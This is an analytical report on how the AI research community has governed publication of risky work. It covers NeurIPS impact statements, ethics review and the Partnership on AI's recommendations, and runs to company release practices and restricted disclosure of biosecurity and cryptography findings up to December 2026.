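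Prunkl and colleagues also describe an earlier British experiment in which a research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their projects. None addressed future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. The GPT-3 team likewise included people who worked mainly on analysing the model's social effects. Lack of expertise is therefore a good reason to give authors help, but most teams at NeurIPS had no such help.

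Theorists complained that their work was too far from any application for them to say anything sensible about its impact. NeurIPS had allowed for this, yet 75% of authors in the theory category wrote a statement anyway. In the sample that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, 9% of statements cited the theoretical nature of the work as a reason to expect no consequences, or no harmful ones. Another 10% acknowledged that the work was theoretical but described possible effects or said there might be indirect ones. One suggested that the results could help people design tools to protect against leaks of private information.

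If AI advances through many small papers, as Shevlane argues, and no single paper makes much difference, then a single paper is the wrong unit for judging social impact. This is a harder objection, and it applies to practical work too. In one statement from the Nanayakkara sample, researchers wrote that they had improved an existing capability without introducing a radically new one, so their work was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology. Most researchers could truthfully write the same, even if their papers together made mass surveillance much cheaper. Shevlane suggests that delaying all of a laboratory's papers for a year might fit the real risk better, though it would seem arbitrary. Taylor thought it would not help for authors to speculate about long-range threats to humanity's existence, because nobody could act on the answer.

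Authors also had reasons not to be candid. Describing a serious risk could lead a reviewer to flag the paper, and Prunkl and colleagues add that companies have commercial and legal reasons to play down the risks of their own research. NeurIPS promised not to reject papers over the statement alone, but this was only partly reassuring because hardly anyone knew how reviewers would use it. Fear of rejection would explain why the statements leaned towards benefits, as would researchers' habit of describing public benefits in funding applications. Prunkl and colleagues propose prizes for good statements, which would reward candour without adding to the threat of rejection.

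Some researchers thought the exercise would become a formality, or already was one. One respondent to the survey expected authors to take "inspiration" from previous years' statements. Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." NeurIPS had encouraged this by supplying stock sentences, and Nanayakkara and colleagues found authors repeating the one about no foreseeable consequence. The timing made the problem worse, because university ethics boards and funders ask about harm before a project begins, while NeurIPS authors write their statements after the research is finished, when it is too late to change it. The British research funder UKRI had dropped its separate impact statement because it wanted applicants to build the subject into their project plans.

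In the statement's defence, Ashurst and colleagues argue, fairly, that one year with so little guidance cannot show what such a rule might achieve. Some respondents also said the statement had forced them to reflect, but reflection benefits society only if it changes what people do. Hecht and colleagues had hoped researchers would change the technologies they create, and none of the three studies tested whether anyone did.

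### The checklist and the growth of ethics review

The chairs of the 2021 conference concluded from a survey of authors and other discussions that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They replaced the statement with a checklist on responsible research, which also covers matters such as reproducibility. One item reads, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Examples in the guidance included disinformation, surveillance, the energy used to train huge models, and harm to groups that already face discrimination.

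Under the checklist, NeurIPS still expected authors to discuss harm but no longer asked them to discuss benefits, which they had done readily. They could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, which Ashurst and colleagues saw as an advantage because a section after the main text can look like an afterthought. But the discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room, but authors could use the extra page for something else. Researchers also lost a clearly labelled section that they could collect and compare from year to year.

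NeurIPS expanded its ethics review at the same time. It recruited 105 ethics reviewers for 2021 and assigned them to every flagged paper, even those unlikely to be accepted. Shevlane reports that the chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight on condition that the authors make changes. In its retrospective, NeurIPS also reports one rejection and "a small number" of conditional acceptances, and says most of the issues reviewers raised were not serious enough to prevent publication.

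One of the eight papers described a way to identify people from their style of playing chess, and implied that the method would work on other behaviour, such as writing. The chairs decided that the paper did not address the ethical issues sufficiently, and accepted it conditionally. A fuller discussion may make readers more careful, but it does not reduce the method's ability to identify anonymous writers.

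The organisers would not have regarded this as a failure, since they described the reviews as educational and said they did not want to police submissions. Shevlane finds that the usual remedy for a troubling paper was to change its wording. He attributes this to the fact that a conference can influence a paper's text before publication but has no say over who later uses the method. Late in the process, the organisers searched the accepted papers for the word "surveillance". Such a search finds papers that discuss surveillance carelessly but misses papers that make it easier without mentioning it.

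Other conferences had adopted versions of these rules by 2022, when Shevlane surveyed them. The main conferences on language processing asked for some kind of impact statement and carried out ethics reviews. ICLR encouraged authors to include an ethics statement and let reviewers flag papers, while ICML expected authors to identify and address any risks. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, strongly encouraged authors to discuss ethics and asked reviewers to give them credit for the depth of that discussion. Giving credit partly answers the objection about candour, in a field whose NeurIPS authors had written comparatively little.

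## The Partnership on AI's six recommendations and what became of them

The NeurIPS rules covered only papers submitted to the conference. The Partnership on AI tried to reach laboratories as well as conferences. Companies including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and its members also include universities and civil society groups. It can advise its members but cannot compel them. On 6 May 2021 it published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which it described as a first step.

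### From a dinner to a white paper

In early March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Partnership and OpenAI hosted a dinner for AI researchers. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company that had made a breakthrough, for instance in generating video or automatically finding software flaws. They had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) reports that some guests found it hard to imagine keeping a large advance secret, because news leaks. Other laboratories might also publish similar work within months or years. It therefore seemed more realistic to treat review as a way of gaining time. Many guests added that a team can prevent misuse more easily while designing a project than after finishing it.

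After the dinner, a survey of 20 researchers, which Leibowicz and colleagues call unscientific, found three camps. One thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another saw a use for review before publication, and the third preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication, it should adopt common rules instead of leaving each organisation to design its own.

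The Partnership held more meetings over the next two years, including two workshops in May 2020 with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group. Several people who had already shaped the debate helped with the 2021 paper. Ovadya and Abuhamad contributed to it, and Brundage, Hecht, Prunkl and Shevlane gave feedback.

### What the Partnership asked for

The recommendations concern downstream consequences, the effects of research after publication, including accidents and misuse. The first two are for individual researchers. The first is to report more in their papers: what the work adds, what it is for, what its consequences might be, and how much computing power it took. The computing figure helps other researchers repeat the work and also indicates what an attacker would need to train a similar model. The second is to make it normal to discuss consequences during a project,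 for example by holding a seminar or asking colleagues in other disciplines.

The Partnership on AI recommended that research leaders, such as professors and managers, review consequences early, ideally when someone first proposes an idea and the team can still change its plans. It also recommended that they commend people who point out risks. Researchers otherwise have good reasons to keep quiet, since they might lose funding, or a rival might publish first while their own paper is delayed in review.

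The Partnership on AI recommended that conferences and journals ask peer reviewers to assess how well authors discuss the consequences of their work. It also recommended a separate review, by experts from several disciplines, for papers that may be too dangerous to publish in full. These experts would look for a way to publish the work in some form, for example by leaving out part of it, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

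One of the scheme's two main rules is that the amount of original reflection in a paper should be proportional to the paper's contribution. Every paper on face recognition shares the risk of surveillance, and nobody learns much if each repeats the same warning. Researchers who make a small improvement can cite an earlier discussion and add a sentence or two on what their own work changes, but those who make a breakthrough should write much more.

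Under the second rule, peer reviewers judge how well authors have discussed the risks, much as they judge how well authors have dealt with earlier literature. The separate panel decides whether the work is too risky to publish. It should not rely only on the risks that the authors list, so that a paper is not rejected because its authors were candid.

The proportionality rule does not solve the problem of harm that accumulates across many small papers, since each needs only a brief statement. The Partnership acknowledged in a footnote that a small improvement could push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and left such cases to the separate panel. But that panel reviews only flagged papers, one at a time.

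### One case: swapping faces in video

The Partnership briefly mentions research on manipulating video, which can help film studios with digital effects but can also help people make fake videos of someone without their consent. It uses the example only to explain what authors should report, but the other recommendations apply to it too. Suppose a team finds a way to swap faces using a single photograph, where earlier methods needed several minutes of video.

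Before writing their paper, the researchers would ask colleagues who study harassment what risks they had missed. The paper would name film effects as the intended use and cite existing work on the general dangers of fake video. Its own discussion would explain that, because the method needs only a single photograph, anyone with a picture on a staff web page becomes a possible target. It would also mention any software that can detect the fakes and report the computing power required, because many more people could abuse a method that runs on a home computer than one that needs a data centre.

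Ideally, the head of the laboratory would have raised the subject before the project began, when the team could still decide to build a detector alongside the generator. The head would also have openly thanked any student who objected to the project, even if the objection made the group miss a conference deadline.

At the conference, the peer reviewers would mark the paper down for a thin discussion of abuse, but not for using a dangerous method. The panel might publish the paper but release the code only to film studios and researchers who build detectors. If a second team submitted the same method with a bland paragraph on ethics, the reviewers should score that paper lower, but the panel should restrict its code in the same way.

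Choosing the recipients would be difficult because anyone can claim to be working on detection, as the Partnership on AI notes on its project page. The panel would also come too late if the team had already posted its code with a preprint.

### The harms the Partnership expected

The Partnership spent six pages on ways its advice could go wrong. Researchers and overworked reviewers would lose time. Badly designed rules could turn into box-ticking and make people resent the subject, and a completed review might create a false sense of security. Authors might hide serious risks or play down their contribution to avoid having to reflect on it. A detailed account of possible misuse could show criminals what to do, though a conference could require the account for review and cut parts of it before publication. Researchers might also avoid basic science that has no obvious benefit, and people from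 different cultures would disagree about what counts as harm.

There was already some evidence of box-ticking at NeurIPS, with stock sentences and statements written in under two hours. The worry that authors would play down their contribution seems less serious, because they need to impress the same reviewers with it.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warned in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), its report on the May workshops, that people with a stake in a model could use the pretence of an "alternative release strategy" to suppress evidence of the model's risks and avoid a charge of censorship. The Partnership described a similar case on its project page, in which a company protects its intellectual property and calls this social responsibility. Neither organisation offered outsiders a reliable way to tell a real safety reason from an excuse. The Montreal institute did suggest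 that publishers keep a public list of rejected papers with the reasons, but it would not cover papers that a company never submits.

The Partnership also wanted to protect researchers who delay publishing their work. It suggested that they publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the paper. When the paper appears, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the paper existed when the hash was published. Researchers could also keep a log of accepted but delayed papers to show to employers.

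### An advisory board and risk levels

All six recommendations depend on someone's judgement of risk, so the Partnership also put forward two ideas for discussion. One was an advisory body for AI modelled on the US biosecurity board that had handled the bird flu papers. The Partnership recognised that the board covers only one country and that, because the board reversed its first recommendation, it is unclear whether anyone would have obeyed it.

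The other idea was to sort AI research into risk levels, as biologists do with laboratory work. Research might belong at a higher level if it made an activity vastly easier to do on a large scale, involved vulnerable groups, or helped machines impersonate people. The last criterion would probably cover most work on language models today, which makes it a poor way to identify unusually risky papers.

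The Montreal institute proposed a numerical version. Each type of risk would have a fixed weight for how dangerous its consequences could be. A reviewer would score the likelihood of each relevant risk from 0 to 5, multiply it by the weight, and add up the products. A risk with a weight of 4 and a likelihood of 3 would add 12 points. The publisher would average the reviewers' totals, and if the average passed a threshold, it would reject the paper, send it to outside experts, or impose stricter conditions. The method is transparent, but a reviewer who overlooks a risk gives it no points, so a careless review makes a paper look safer.

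No public body of the proposed kind appears to advise AI researchers on what to publish, and the field has no common scale for rating risk. Some organisations have rated tools in a single area. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that the research organisations RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience placed 13 biological design tools in a high-risk category. Eight of the 13 were open-source, so the rating came too late to affect their release.

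### Companies take over the decision

OpenAI had moved on from staged release before the Partnership's paper appeared, and from 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an interface. In *OpenAI API* (2020), it explained that the income would pay for research, that smaller companies would struggle to run such a large model, and that an interface would make it easier to respond to misuse. The Partnership also listed an interface among its release options, because the owner can limit how much each person uses the model. Unlike a staged release, which ends with everyone getting the weights, an interface lets the owner withhold them indefinitely.

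OpenAI withheld more with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, data, training method and computing power, the last of which was one of the three things the Partnership had asked researchers to report. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Both reasons may be sincere, but since both favor withholding these details, a reader cannot tell how much either one mattered.

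Competition seems to have been the main reason at Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder to publish research in order to protect its lead. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included several layers of approval and a six-month embargo on certain papers. Sherwood News's *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work that made Google's own models look weak and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

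These accounts all come from one newspaper's sources. If they are right, DeepMind had built the kind of internal review that the Partnership recommended but was using it for a different purpose. Holding back a paper on a rival's weaknesses could reduce safety, since the rival's users would not learn about them. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now release a program like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as readily as it once had.

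Anthropic took a different approach in November 2026, when it released one model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The public gets most of the model's abilities, and Anthropic grants access to the rest based on the customer's work.

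### A journal that restricted the data

The closest match to the Partnership's sixth recommendation came from biology. Companies that make DNA to order screen each request for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available AI tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer and found that screening software could not reliably detect the new versions. They worked with four DNA companies on patches, which greatly improved detection.

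The project began in late 2023, and the team kept it confidential until DNA companies had widely adopted the patches. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, other scientists can request these from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, by giving their name, employer and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of secrecy. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard and can release it more widely if the danger passes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.

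For one paper, IBBIS now provides the channel that the bird flu papers lacked in 2012, and Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse such a system. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the problem had a technical fix and the team knew which companies had to install it. A team with a new face-swapping method would have neither advantage.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

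Anthropic at first published what its models discovered about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published four more papers, on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. One contained a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the US standards.

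Anthropic and OpenAI treated another set of findings differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods, and Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they have restricted access to the research. The companies said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move faster to the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than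 they had intended.

Anthropic's choice of what to publish and what to withhold follows the reasoning of coordinated disclosure. It published attacks that threatened no system in use, and withheld methods that might help an attacker before defenders had replaced the old cryptography. But no single maker can issue the patch, because replacing the internet's cryptography requires action from a vast number of organisations, so the secrecy has no obvious end date. Rivals also now know from the announcement that there are weaknesses to look for. The Partnership had noted on its project page that merely announcing a new capability can sometimes be dangerous.

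The government wanted to go further. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that after the laboratories told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, how fast they were progressing, the Trump administration asked them to pause this work. It is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

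Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued against slowing down research. She supported careful disclosure but wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If others can find the same weaknesses, a pause leaves defenders ignorant for longer without protecting them. This is a strong argument against stopping the research, but it does not mean the companies must publish an attack while people still depend on the old systems.

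Another drawback of secrecy is that unpublished work escapes outside scrutiny. Yoshua Bengio and Charlotte Stix raised this objection in 2025, as did Ajeya Cotra in 2026. In the cryptography case, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to check, because even a computer-verified proof needs human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. The December findings are not public, so outsiders can't check them in either way. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) took the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent, but that reassurance comes from the companies that made the discoveries.

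The Partnership suggested that a pool of outside specialists, bound by non-disclosure agreements, advise companies on difficult releases. These specialists could check a company's account of the danger without publishing the attack, although the public would still have to trust them.

### Which recommendations people followed

| Recommendation | Practice by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report more in papers | Partly followed: conferences ask about harm, but companies leave out basic facts about their largest models |
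| Discuss consequences during research | No systematic record |
| Review consequences early | Companies review work before release; little is public about reviews at the start of a project |
| Commend people who point out risks | No systematic record |
| Have peer reviewers assess the discussion of consequences | Followed in some form at several large conferences |
| Review risky papers separately | Followed at NeurIPS, though mostly by changing the text; *Science* accepted restricted data in one case |

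The Partnership can take only limited credit for the recommendations that people followed, because it was partly writing down what NeurIPS was already trying. The conference had used separate ethics reviewers since 2020 and had introduced its checklist in March 2021, before the Partnership's paper came out.

The two recommendations with no record of uptake both concern everyday behaviour inside laboratories. Few people write down corridor conversations or a manager's thanks, so these are harder to count than the statements and review forms that conferences produce. Researchers may well be following this advice, but nobody appears to have measured it.

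The common rules that the dinner guests wanted in 2019 do not exist either. Conferences ask for different things, and each company sets its own terms for access to its models. In the cryptography case, two rival companies coordinated with each other and with the government, but privately and only after making the discoveries.
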